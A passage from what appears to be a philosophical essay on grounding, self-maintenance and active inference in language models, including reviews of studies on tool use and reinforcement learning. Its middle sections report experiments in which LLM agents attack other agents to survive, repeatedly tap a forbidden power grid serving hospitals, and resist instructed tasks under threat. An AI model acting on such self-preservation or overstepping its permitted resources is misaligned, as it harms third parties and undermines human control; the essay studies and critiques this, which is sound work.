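The ratings and property lists support a limited version of the claim, that models trained on text know less than people about the sensory and motor side of concepts. They don't show that this knowledge must come from the learner's own body. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that such models exploit the grounding that humans have put into text without being grounded themselves. That describes where the knowledge came from, but a model that has learned from text how fragile cups behave still has knowledge it can use.

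None of these experiments tests for felt experience. A model could give the same ratings as people whether or not it felt anything, and a person who had lost their sense of smell could still rate roses as fragrant. Cojocariu, who holds that organisms achieve grounding through experience, concludes that no language-based test can distinguish real grounding from sufficient skill with words. If so, critics can't use the models' poor sensorimotor ratings as evidence that grounding is missing, because better ratings would not have persuaded them that it was present.

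## Self-maintenance as the source of what matters to a system

According to the claim about mattering, information means something to a system only if the system must maintain its own existence. On this view, every language model lacks such a stake, and could know exactly how fragile cups behave yet have no reason to mind when one breaks. Macrine (2026), in *Beyond the Engine*, accepts that language models have remarkable reasoning ability but calls them "devoid of any intrinsic stake in their own operational survival". The claim's plausibility comes from how living bodies regulate themselves, for example through thirst.

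### How water comes to matter

A human body loses water all day and stops working if it loses too much. It must therefore keep its water level within bounds, along with other variables such as temperature and blood oxygen.

The brain has to infer the state of the body, such as how much water it holds, from internal signals. Sensing these signals is called interoception. A dry mouth may be a sign of dehydration or only of nerves. Pezzulo and colleagues describe thirst, hunger, cold and fatigue as hidden states that the brain infers in this way, much as it infers an object from the image on the retina.

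Waiting for a shortage would be risky, so the brain also predicts what the body will need and prepares for it, which biologists call allostasis. For example, a hiker who isn't thirsty yet fills a bottle before crossing dry hills. People can also meet the same need in very different ways. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, mention opening a refrigerator, asking a waiter and, for someone stranded on an island, lighting a fire to attract a passing ship. The fire matters to the castaway because it may eventually lead to a drink.

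On this account, moving out of the expected range is bad for the organism, and whatever moves it back toward that range is good. Homeostatic reinforcement learning applies this idea to training artificial agents. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains, the agent has a drive that measures how far its internal state is from a set point, and its reward is proportional to how much that drive falls.

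Suppose the set point for water is 100 units and a drink adds 8. If an agent is at 90 units, the drink cuts its distance to the set point from 10 to 2, which is a reward of 8. If the agent is at 100, the same drink raises the distance from 0 to 8, which is a reward of −8. The difference in reward comes entirely from the state of the agent's body.

### Preferences in a body and in a program

Active inference represents a need like thirst as a set of preferred observations, and policies that lead to them have lower expected free energy. Suppose an animal's preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to signals that its body is hydrated and 0.05 to signals that it is dehydrated. The animal predicts a 0.9 probability of being hydrated if it walks to a stream and 0.2 if it stays put. If both policies are equally informative, walking scores 0.9 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.05), or 0.35 nats.

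A programmer could give a simulated agent the same preferences, or swap them:

| Preferred signals | Score for walking to the stream | Score for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrated 0.95, dehydrated 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.41 |
| Hydrated 0.05, dehydrated 0.95 | 2.70 | 0.64 |

The agent chooses the action with the lower score, so the one with the swapped preferences stays and dries out. The mathematics works equally well in both rows. But an animal born with the swapped preferences would soon die, whereas the program would run until somebody stopped it.

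Pezzulo and colleagues contrast an organism's own needs with the goals that developers supply. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because animals don't choose to be thirsty either; evolution made them that way. A more convincing reason to call an animal's preferences its own is that the animal depends on satisfying them.

Engineers can make a machine look after itself, but they have to decide how much that should count. In a review of such designs, Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives each internal variable, such as battery charge or motor strain, a preferred range and a cost for leaving it. The agent's reward is then

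reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

where λ is a number that the designer sets. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal damage. The formula doesn't guarantee it. If λ is 0.1, a task worth 10 outweighs an internal cost of 50. Animals also risk their health for rewards, but no reward can compensate an animal for fatal dehydration, because it would not be there to benefit. Candia-Rivera says that artificial systems have only computational stand-ins for this kind of concern.

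### Expected free energy as an agent's own norm

In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese ask what it would take for an artificial agent to be the source of its own values. They start from two properties of organisms. An organism is autonomous because it consists of processes that keep one another from breaking down. It is also adaptive because it acts to avoid conditions that would push it towards breakdown. Together these properties give an organism, even a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison, a point of view from which events are good or bad.

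A machine that produces its own parts is hard to build, so Kiverstein and colleagues consider habits instead. A habit such as smoking sustains itself because each repetition strengthens the processes that lead to the next one, and it would fade if the smoker stopped. A robot could acquire habits of movement in the same way, and situations would then be good or bad for it depending on whether they helped sustain those habits.

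This proposal weakens the claim it is meant to support. Cigarettes matter to smokers even though smoking doesn't help keep them alive. If habits are enough for things to matter, the system has to maintain a pattern of behaviour rather than its own existence. The proposal also wouldn't imply that things matter to a language model just because it has regular ways of talking. A chatbot with fixed weights keeps its polite phrases whether or not it uses them, so they don't depend on repetition as a habit does.

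Kiverstein and colleagues then ask whether active inference can describe such an agent mathematically. Minimising free energy isn't enough, because almost anything can be described as doing so. When two pendulums hanging from the same beam synchronise, for example, a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Unlike the pendulums, organisms can compare possible actions and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy.

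Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of a simulated bacterium, built by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, that can either run forwards or tumble into a new direction. It tumbles while it expects to learn more from tumbling, and runs when it expects running to bring the rising food concentration it prefers. Changes in its free energy over time also serve as feedback on how well it is doing. Kiverstein and colleagues take this as support for their proposal that minimising expected free energy could be an agent's own norm.

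But this norm has no content until something supplies the preferences. As the table illustrates, an agent that seeks water and one that avoids it both minimise expected free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues would answer that the preferences come from the agent's history of acting, but they describe this informally and leave formal models to later research. They also acknowledge that in most active inference models so far, the modellers specified the possible actions in advance.

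Some critics doubt that the mathematics fits organisms. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argue that a system that keeps returning to the same states will forget its past, whereas metamorphosis or learning a skill changes an organism permanently. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the theory's models are idealisations, which can describe a system usefully without being literally true of it. That defence is reasonable, but it makes it harder to derive a norm from the models. If a model can represent an agent as minimising expected free energy when the agent only approximately does so, the model's success doesn't show that minimising it is a norm for the agent.

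### Does the body have to be real?

The simulated bacterium prefers food but doesn't eat. It exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, and it would keep running just as well if it never found food. This supports the objection that the simulation only models autonomy, and that real autonomy needs a material body that produces and maintains itself through its own processes.

The strength of this objection depends on what kind of property autonomy is. A simulated chess game is still a game of chess, but a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything. Similarly, a simulation might have autonomy if autonomy is a pattern of dependence among processes, but it can't if autonomy requires an object that physically falls apart unless it acts. Kiverstein and colleagues leave the question open, though one of them, Froese, took a stricter view in a 2019 paper with Shigeru Taguchi. They argued that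 an organism's goals belong to it because its existence results from what it does, and no simulated agent meets that condition.

Froese and Taguchi also argued that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, so engineers would need to build in some indeterminacy. This argument is less persuasive. Connecting the simulated bacterium to a source of random numbers would remove the determinism, but it's hard to see how that would give the bacterium anything to lose.

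A robot with a real battery falls between the bacterium and its simulation. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* offers a useful test called vulnerability, which requires that the state of the body affect the agent's ability to regulate that state. A robot meets this test if its motors weaken as its battery drains, because reaching the charger then gets harder the longer it waits. Its low battery is closer to hunger than a number subtracted from a score is. But the robot doesn't build or repair itself, and it will start again if someone charges it a month after the battery runs out.

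### Knowing a fact and caring about it

Even if only self-maintaining systems can care about anything, other systems may be able to represent facts. A vet can know that a dog is dehydrated and how severely. The dog doesn't know what dehydration is, but its condition matters to the dog in a way that it can't matter to the vet. The self-maintenance account explains well why the condition matters to the dog, but it doesn't explain what makes the vet's belief a belief about dehydration, or what makes it true.

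Active inference itself separates an agent's beliefs from its preferences. In the stream example, the agent expects to be hydrated with probability 0.9 if it walks, and swapping its preferences doesn't change that expectation. Two agents could agree on every fact about streams, bodies and water, and one would still seek what the other avoided. Some active inference models use a single prior as both belief and preference, but that is the modeller's choice.

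Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably and contrast them with information, by which they mean a statistical correlation between two systems. They are right that a correlation alone doesn't make anything meaningful to a system. But their contrast leaves out representations that can be true or false. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state can represent something if training selected it for the information it carries. That account might be wrong, but an argument about relevance doesn't refute it.

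Defenders of the claim can reply that a system without needs couldn't tell which facts are relevant to its situation. Almost anything it knows might be relevant, and it can't check everything. An organism avoids this problem because its needs and past actions have already shaped what it notices. Philosophers have raised this problem as an objection to AI for decades, and it was a serious one for programs that reasoned from long lists of facts.

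However, the facts that are relevant to a task need not be relevant to whoever performs it. An accountant can pick out the receipts that affect a client's tax bill without having any stake in the bill. Text also contains much evidence about which facts people consider relevant to a given purpose. The accountant does have needs of their own, and may have learned to recognise relevance only because of them. But even if people learn the skill that way, it doesn't follow that every system must.

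An organism's needs help explain why its model covers some things and leaves out others. An active inference agent tends to look for information where it expects to find what it prefers, so a thirsty animal will learn more about streams than about rocks. But needs don't determine whether the model is accurate about what it covers. People also care about events that can't affect their survival. Pezzulo and Levin point out that a person can work to stabilise food prices over the coming century, well beyond their own lifetime.

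### Language models that must find energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested language model agents that needed energy to stay alive in a simulation. The agents were run by eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by stepping on an energy source. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared from the grid. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers described these rules in the instructions but never told the agents to survive.

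In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. In another, an agent had to fetch treasure within 20 steps, either along a safe path or across poison that would make it "die soon".

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied with treasure task, safe path | Complied with treasure task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
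| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite of GPT-4o and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models a tendency to make survival-oriented decisions, and that this tendency can override their instructions.

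The results don't look like a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half of its trials but crossed poison every time the task required it. GPT-4.1-mini avoided the poison in most trials but never attacked. Refusing to cross may not reflect a wish to live, since an agent might refuse because it expects to die before finishing the task.

The samples are also small. The percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, so the number of trials in which GPT-4o attacked fell from five to one. Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives that difference a p-value of about 0.08.

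The main alternative explanation is that the models were continuing a familiar kind of story. According to the instructions, agents "die" and can "attack and kill" others. Each turn, an agent received its age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants, and had to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Human writing is full of characters in such situations, and a language model would be able to predict how they tend to behave. Masumori and Ikegami obtained similar behaviour when they changed "kill" to "eliminate", but that change leaves most of the story in place.

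The game condition added only the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's peaceful behaviour after reading it may mean that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. Imitation explains the result at least as well, because the added sentence changes the kind of story the model would imitate. An agent that wanted to live might also behave peacefully if it learned that nothing was at stake, so this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. Masumori and Ikegami say it is still unclear whether the behaviour reflects genuine goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

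The language model also had nothing to lose in the simulation, even if its characters did. When an agent's energy ran out, the program removed its character from the grid, but GPT-4o's weights did not change. The same model could be playing both the attacker and the character it killed.

### Newer survival experiments

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) did instruct their agents to survive. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, and each lost a unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Across 570 runs with 11 models, scarcity increased the forbidden behaviour in nearly half the models. But the need to survive can't explain why some models tapped the grid repeatedly, with up to 36 violations in a simulation, even when they had enough power to survive without taking any.

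Mohammadi and Yavari also added a variable for guilt, which rose after an agent used the grid. Once it passed a threshold, the program added a description of the feeling to the agent's input. The guilt variable and a similar one for satisfaction together reduced violations by up to 54%. The agents' behaviour therefore responded to a description of an inner state that a programmer had invented, as one would expect if the models were role-playing.

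*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and a fourth co-author, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents, five small open models, lost energy for every token they generated. Larger models lost more: 1,000 tokens used 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents gained energy by answering exam questions, and one that reached zero stopped acting until another agent donated some.

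The instructions gave survival as the primary motivation, followed by a goal. When the goal was for each agent to maximise its own energy, none donated any in the main experiment. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to the larger models, and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which it never did under the selfish goal. A single sentence could therefore largely determine how the agents treated their own survival. This doesn't prove that they had no stake in surviving, since animals also sacrifice themselves for others. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy.

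*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links models' risky behaviour under threat to a persona vector for self-preservation, a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a personality trait. It suggests that developers could use the vector to detect and reduce the behaviour. A trait learned from human text is better explained by imitation than by a need to stay in existence, though it can still cause real harm.

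In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) make the closest attempt to build a system to which things matter because it must maintain itself. Their agent has a simulated body that can deteriorate and fail. It learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it, and chooses its words according to how the partner's response would affect the rest of its life. When the experimenters reset its body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent could continue.

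Unlike GPT-4o on the grid, this agent learns from what happens to its body, and its words have consequences for it that a chatbot's words normally don't. But Chen and Chen count a simulated body as a body if its condition persists and limits what the agent can do. By that standard, they count Masumori and Ikegami's agents as having a life to lose too. Someone who thinks only a material body can give an agent a stake would reject both cases, and the agent's behaviour could not settle the disagreement.

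## Tool use and training on the results of actions

The agents in the survival experiments could act and then see what happened. Much of the case against language models assumes that the models do neither, but since 2023 developers have been giving them tools and training them on the results of their actions. If the models lacked action, these changes may have supplied it.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) expected something like this. They also use active inference, and conclude that language models already fit the theory except for one missing connection. They think the difference between organisms and generative AI described in *Generating meaning* is not fundamental and may mostly disappear.

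### Outputs that already act

Kulveit and colleagues treat a language model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket. People post the outputs on web pages, carry out the plans in them, feed them to other software and pick up ideas from them. All of this can change the internet text that developers use to train later models, so outputs can affect future inputs, though slowly and indirectly.

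The model lacks perception of these effects. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and that training mostly did not include the effects of earlier models' outputs. Kulveit and colleagues compare the model to a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation that switches every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. They argue that fantasy worlds would seem as real to this listener as current affairs, and they use this to explain some of the falsehoods that models present as fact.

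Action would also help such a system locate itself. Kulveit and colleagues imagine someone whose senses have been replaced by dozens of security camera feeds. The person could find themselves on the screens by knowing their own hair colour, but waving a hand and looking for the person who waves would be very effective.

A language model's outputs change what people do and write, but this is limited evidence that the model is an active inference agent, since a cookbook has the same kind of influence. An active inference agent chooses its actions by predicting their effects, which a cookbook doesn't do, and pretraining never adjusts a model's weights according to what its outputs led to. The criticism that pretraining is passive therefore stands. The more important question is whether developers have since trained models on the results of their actions.

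### Three routes to a tighter loop

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways in which the effects of a model's actions could reach later training:

1. The model's outputs end up in the training data of the next generation, for example because people publish them online.
2. Developers fine-tune future versions on conversations between the model and its users.
3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses directly updating its weights.

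Each loop in this list is "tighter" than the one before, meaning that less time passes between action and learning, successive versions of the model share more of their weights, and interaction makes up more of the training data.

Developers now take the first route deliberately. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes a 32-billion-parameter language model built for programming. The team used reinforcement learning to train an early version to solve software problems, selected its best solutions, and fine-tuned the original model on them. Over three rounds, the fine-tuned model's success rate on a test of real software issues rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. However, the solutions came from exercises the team set, not from public use of the model.

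Developers publish little about which conversations they train on, so it is harder to tell how far they have taken the second route. The third route is not yet normal practice. People still use models with fixed weights, and in 2026 Pezzulo and colleagues listed continual learning among the things current systems lack.

The loop between acting and learning has tightened most in training environments where a model's actions affect its reward, which Kulveit and colleagues counted as only a minimal version of the loop. During CWM's reinforcement learning, the computers on which the model attempted tasks received new weights after every four updates, sometimes in the middle of an attempt. The delay between acting and learning, about a year in the 2023 account, had shrunk to a few training steps. But the model stops learning from its actions when training ends and the developers release a checkpoint.

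The results of a model's actions therefore feed back to it through two loops. In the fast loop, a running model acts, receives the result and selects its next action. In the slow loop, a training program changes the model's weights based on how its actions turned out.

### The fast loop in a coding agent

Suppose a shop's program should take £10 off a £100 order and then add 20% tax, for a total of £108. A test fails because the program returns 110. A coding agent reads the program and finds two possible faults. The program may be adding the tax before it subtracts the discount (100 × 1.2 − 10 = 110), or it may be wrongly adding a £2 delivery charge (108 + 2 = 110).

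Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 that the delivery charge is at fault and 0.3 that the order of the calculation is. It changes the code so that the charge can't apply to this purchase, and runs the test again. If the charge was at fault, there is a 5% chance that the test would fail anyway because the change missed something. The test still fails with 110. The agent gave this outcome a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.335, so its surprisal is 1.09 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the order of the calculation is at fault rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.335, or about 0.90. The agent moves the discount ahead of the tax, and the test passes.

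Each step has a counterpart in active inference:

| What the agent does | Active inference description |
|---|---|
| Reads the program and the failed test | Observes the effects of a hidden state, the fault |
| Suspects the delivery charge | Holds a belief q(s) about the fault |
| Changes the code and reruns the test | Acts on its surroundings |
| Reads that the test still fails | Receives a new observation that depends on its action |
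| Suspects the order of the calculation instead | Revises q(s), which is perception |
| Corrects the order and sees the test pass | Acts to bring about a preferred observation |

The agent could also have started with a purely diagnostic test. An order with no discount would come to £120 if the sequence was at fault and £122 if the charge was. This test would identify the fault, with an expected information gain of 0.61 nats compared with 0.50 for the first repair, but the repair had a good chance of fixing it. Expected free energy is a way of weighing these advantages against each other.

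In an example Meta's team published, CWM wrote a program to check whether letters in a string were evenly spaced. It predicted the program's output for several test strings, then ran the program and compared the results with its predictions. The team had not directly trained it to do this. They chose the example to illustrate what such models might do, so it doesn't show how often CWM works this way.

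CWM's results on 500 software issues are better evidence that running code provides useful information. CWM solved 53.9% of the issues with a single attempt at each, and 58.4% when the team generated many attempts and submitted the most common solution. It solved 65.8% when they chose among 16 attempts by running tests, including new ones that CWM had written. The test results evidently helped identify solutions that a vote would have missed.

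The comparison with active inference describes what a coding agent does but doesn't explain how the model does it. Nobody has shown that a language model computes anything like expected free energy when it selects which test to run. The models that investigated crystals in an imaginary laboratory used only about half of their available interventions, which suggests that they often give too little weight to gaining information.

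The model's weights also don't change during the session, so unless the agent saves a note, it will start the next session by treating the delivery charge as the likely problem again.

The fast loop can still count as an action–perception loop. Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) separated the timescales of perception, goal-directed behaviour and learning, and an animal following a smell also revises its beliefs long before it learns anything lasting. But the animal's experience can later change its generative model, while the coding agent's experience changes its model only if a developer trains the model on it.

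Another problem Kulveit and colleagues raised is that a language model's output becomes part of its own input. They compared this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from external influences. Developers of agents now mark which text the model wrote and which came from a tool. These labels partly serve the same function as an animal's copy of its motor commands, because they let a model treat an error message as a response to its own edit. But they only identify the source of the text. If another programmer changes the same file, the agent still has to work out which edit caused the error.

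### How long agents can work alone

The research organisation METR measures how much work AI agents can complete without help. An agent's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

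METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and differences above 16 hours reveal little. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent ran. An agent that fails half the time on tasks of a given length still needs someone to check its work.

Even so, a model that couldn't use the results of its actions would be unlikely to complete many tasks of this length, because it wouldn't correct its early mistakes. So these figures make it hard to argue that current systems are passive when they run. The figures aren't enough to determine where the ability came from, because newer models differ from GPT-4 in their pretraining as well as in their training on actions. Success on these tasks may also imply that an agent has a model of its environment, which is the subject of a theorem about goal-directed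 agents.

### The slow loop: learning from a whole series of actions

Agentic fine-tuning usually uses reinforcement learning from the outcome of a task. CWM, for example, received a description of a software problem and access to a computer on which it could read files, edit them and run commands, for up to 128 turns. When it submitted a solution, a program ran tests that the model had not seen. The reward was 1 if the solution passed all the tests, 0 if it failed any but closely resembled the human solution, and −1 otherwise.

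The model attempted each task eight times, and the training program compared each attempt's score with the average score. Suppose two attempts earned 1 and six earned −1. If all eight are equally long, the average is −0.5 (CWM's method counts longer attempts more heavily). Each successful attempt is 1.5 above the average and each failure is 0.5 below it. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to these differences.

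This training gives an entire series of actions a single score. It therefore makes a pointless step in a successful attempt more likely and a clever diagnostic test in a failed one less likely. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so the errors tend to cancel out over many attempts.

Reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't directly teach a model to predict the results of its actions. The training program ignores text from the environment, such as error messages, when it adjusts the weights. The model learns to do what worked. The reward doesn't measure the model's predictions, though they might improve as a side effect if better predictions lead to better actions.

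Kulveit and colleagues expected that, once the loop was closed, a system trained to minimise prediction error would begin to change the world to match its predictions. In practice, developers have closed the loop mainly with rewards, which train a model to change the world in ways that earn reward. This mechanism is different from the one Kulveit and colleagues expected, though it may be no safer.

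### Whether acting improves prediction

A network can learn to predict consequences or to choose actions from the same record of events. Zhu explains that it learns a world model if it predicts the next observation from the history and the latest action, and a policy if it predicts the next action. Zhu adds that ordinary text gives language models some implicit knowledge of the world, but that training on records of interaction can improve their predictions of what actions will do.

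Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured this improvement in text-based environments. For example, an agent types a command to open a drawer, and the environment returns a description of what is inside. The researchers asked language models to predict the response, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched exactly and correctly stated whether the task was complete. They then fine-tuned smaller models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each environment.

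| Accuracy of predictions | Household tasks | Science experiments | Text adventures | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

The fine-tuned Qwen model also stayed accurate over many steps. Li and colleagues let other language models attempt tasks in the world it simulated, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. For household tasks, the repeated actions succeeded 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment. For the online shop, where a search can return almost anything, the figure was 67%.

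This is strong evidence that a system can learn the consequences of actions without acting, because GPT-4o carried out all the recorded actions for these four environments and the Qwen model trained only on the records. Li and colleagues kept GPT-4o's failures in the data to cover a wider range of behaviour. They found that how much such world models help agents depends critically on how much of the possible behaviour the training data cover.

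The comparison exaggerates how much the fine-tuned model learned about cause and effect. Without examples, GPT-5 predicted only 13.1% of responses in the science environment, compared with 45.8% for the older GPT-4o. With three examples, GPT-5's score rose to 49.4%. GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse at science than GPT-4o, so the test must partly measure familiarity with the wording of the environment's responses, which fine-tuning would also teach.

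CWM's developers also used records of other agents' actions, but far more of them. After ordinary pretraining, they trained the model on recordings of running Python programs, which showed the variables' values after each line. They added 3 million sessions in which two other language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, tried to fix faulty software. In nearly half of these sessions, the developers had introduced the fault on purpose, for example by swapping two variables.

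To see what the recordings contributed, the team trained smaller models with and without them. The recordings of running programs raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but did not improve the models' ability to fix real software. Adding the agents' sessions hardly changed accuracy at predicting outputs, but it reduced the models' average loss on other recorded sessions from 0.38 to 0.29 and raised the share of software issues they solved from 18.4% to 22.1%. Each kind of record mainly improved predictions of the kind of event it contained.

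All of this training was passive as Pezzulo and colleagues define the term, because the learner did not choose the data. Yet the data consisted of actions and their consequences. "Passive" can therefore mean that a learner has no information about the effects of actions, or only that someone else performed the actions. The results from Li and colleagues and from CWM suggest that lacking this information is a much more serious handicap than not performing the actions oneself.

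Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested what a language model can learn from its own actions. They started with recordings of an expert completing tasks. At each point in a recording, the model proposed several actions that the expert had not taken, and the researchers carried these out and recorded what happened. For example, a model learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and receive an error message.

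They used the results in two ways. In the first, they trained the model to predict what followed each action, and then to imitate the expert. The prediction step minimised −ln p(s′|s,a), where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. This is the surprisal of the outcome under a transition model, the kind of world model that active inference requires. In the second, the model compared the results of its own action with those of the expert's action and explained in writing why the expert's was better. The researchers then trained it to produce the explanation and the expert's action together. Neither method used a reward.

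Both methods beat imitation alone for all three models on all eight sets of tasks. In the online shop, learning to predict outcomes raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. In a travel-planning task, which is difficult because plans must satisfy many constraints, explanations helped more, raising the largest model's rate from 17.2% to 32.2%. Learning to predict outcomes also helped on unfamiliar household tasks, where the largest model's rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%.

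Two comparisons suggest that the outcomes were important. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success rate in the online shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When it saw the outcomes, the rate rose to 58.2%. Training the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own, without showing it the results, reached 53.1% at best and soon became unstable.

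However, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it matters who acts, which would require training a second model on the first one's explorations, much as the passenger kitten received the walking kitten's view. They also mainly measured task completion, which is only indirect evidence about the models' predictions. Acting could still help a model by leading it into the situations that its own mistakes create, as it might have helped the taxi network, but the model might learn just as much from the same data if another model had collected them.

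### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, it may add little to what the model learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

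The number of attempts allowed can change which model scores higher. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each, the trained model averages 45% and the original 5%. With 100 attempts at each, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only the first.

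Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the original model's working for 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the originals.

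Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did expand what a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines this method with reinforcement learning. It finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on those, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This improved results both when the model had one attempt at each problem and when it had 256. The improvement contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never play a part in expanding what a model can solve, but the new reasoning still came from the teacher.

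CWM's developers used a similar technique on problems that the model never solved, because training had no successes to reinforce on them. They showed the model the hidden tests as hints, which raised its success rate from zero to about 30%, and removed the hints later in training.

These results count against the idea that acting and receiving rewards is enough to take a model far beyond its pretraining. They bear less directly on tool use, because in most of the tasks Yue and colleagues studied, the model wrote one long answer that the training program marked right or wrong, so it received no new information while working. A coding agent, by contrast, receives facts from its tests that may not appear anywhere in its training text. The models studied were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues call for longer training and interaction with environments over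 several turns.

In active inference researchers' account of the hippocampus, much of the structure is in place before an animal explores, and action then calibrates it. If that counts as grounded learning in a rat, they need a further reason to dismiss reinforcement learning for mainly selecting abilities a language model already has.

### Differences of degree and of kind

In 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues considered systems that interact and still saw important differences. The interactive stage comes late and is short compared with pretraining, people impose the goals, and the systems do not seek information for its own sake.

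CWM's training supports the first point. Pretraining and the later training on recorded actions used 13 trillion tokens. The batch sizes imply that the first 16,500 steps of reinforcement learning used at most about 160 billion tokens, or 1.2% as many. A third of those tokens repeated earlier fine-tuning data, and many of the reinforcement learning tasks involved no tools.

Developers have a practical reason to put interaction late. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, without first showing them expert demonstrations of the tasks, training was unstable and gave the worst results. But developers could still move interaction earlier or extend it, so the order and length of the stages are differences of degree. The critics do not specify how much interaction would be enough. If they think 1% is too little and 50% is enough, they need evidence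 that what a model learns changes somewhere in between.

A released checkpoint has fixed weights, so it doesn't learn from its experience at all, which looks like a difference in kind from an animal. Kulveit and colleagues would look instead at a series of versions, each trained partly on the outputs of the previous one. That series does learn from its actions, but much more slowly than an animal does. Whether the difference is one of kind or degree therefore depends on whether the system in question is the checkpoint or the series.

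*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) develops the complaint about goals with the example of an AI laboratory assistant told to finish a chemical test efficiently. When the mixture becomes unexpectedly acidic, the assistant might quickly add a strong base, which could splash or damage the sample. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but they would have to foresee every such hazard. Wen argues that an active inference agent would prefer to avoid spills and damage from the start, and would measure the acidity first to reduce its uncertainty.

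The second half of this argument is better than the first. Expected free energy does give an agent a reason to measure before it acts. But someone still has to choose the agent's preferences, just as someone has to choose a reward. The simulated agent, for example, could seek water or avoid it depending on the preferences it was given.

A developer either set an agent's goal or did not, so the goal's origin is not a matter of degree. But an agent's preferences are separate from its predictions, so the objection about where its goals come from belongs with the claim about whether anything matters to it. More training on the results of actions would not answer that objection.

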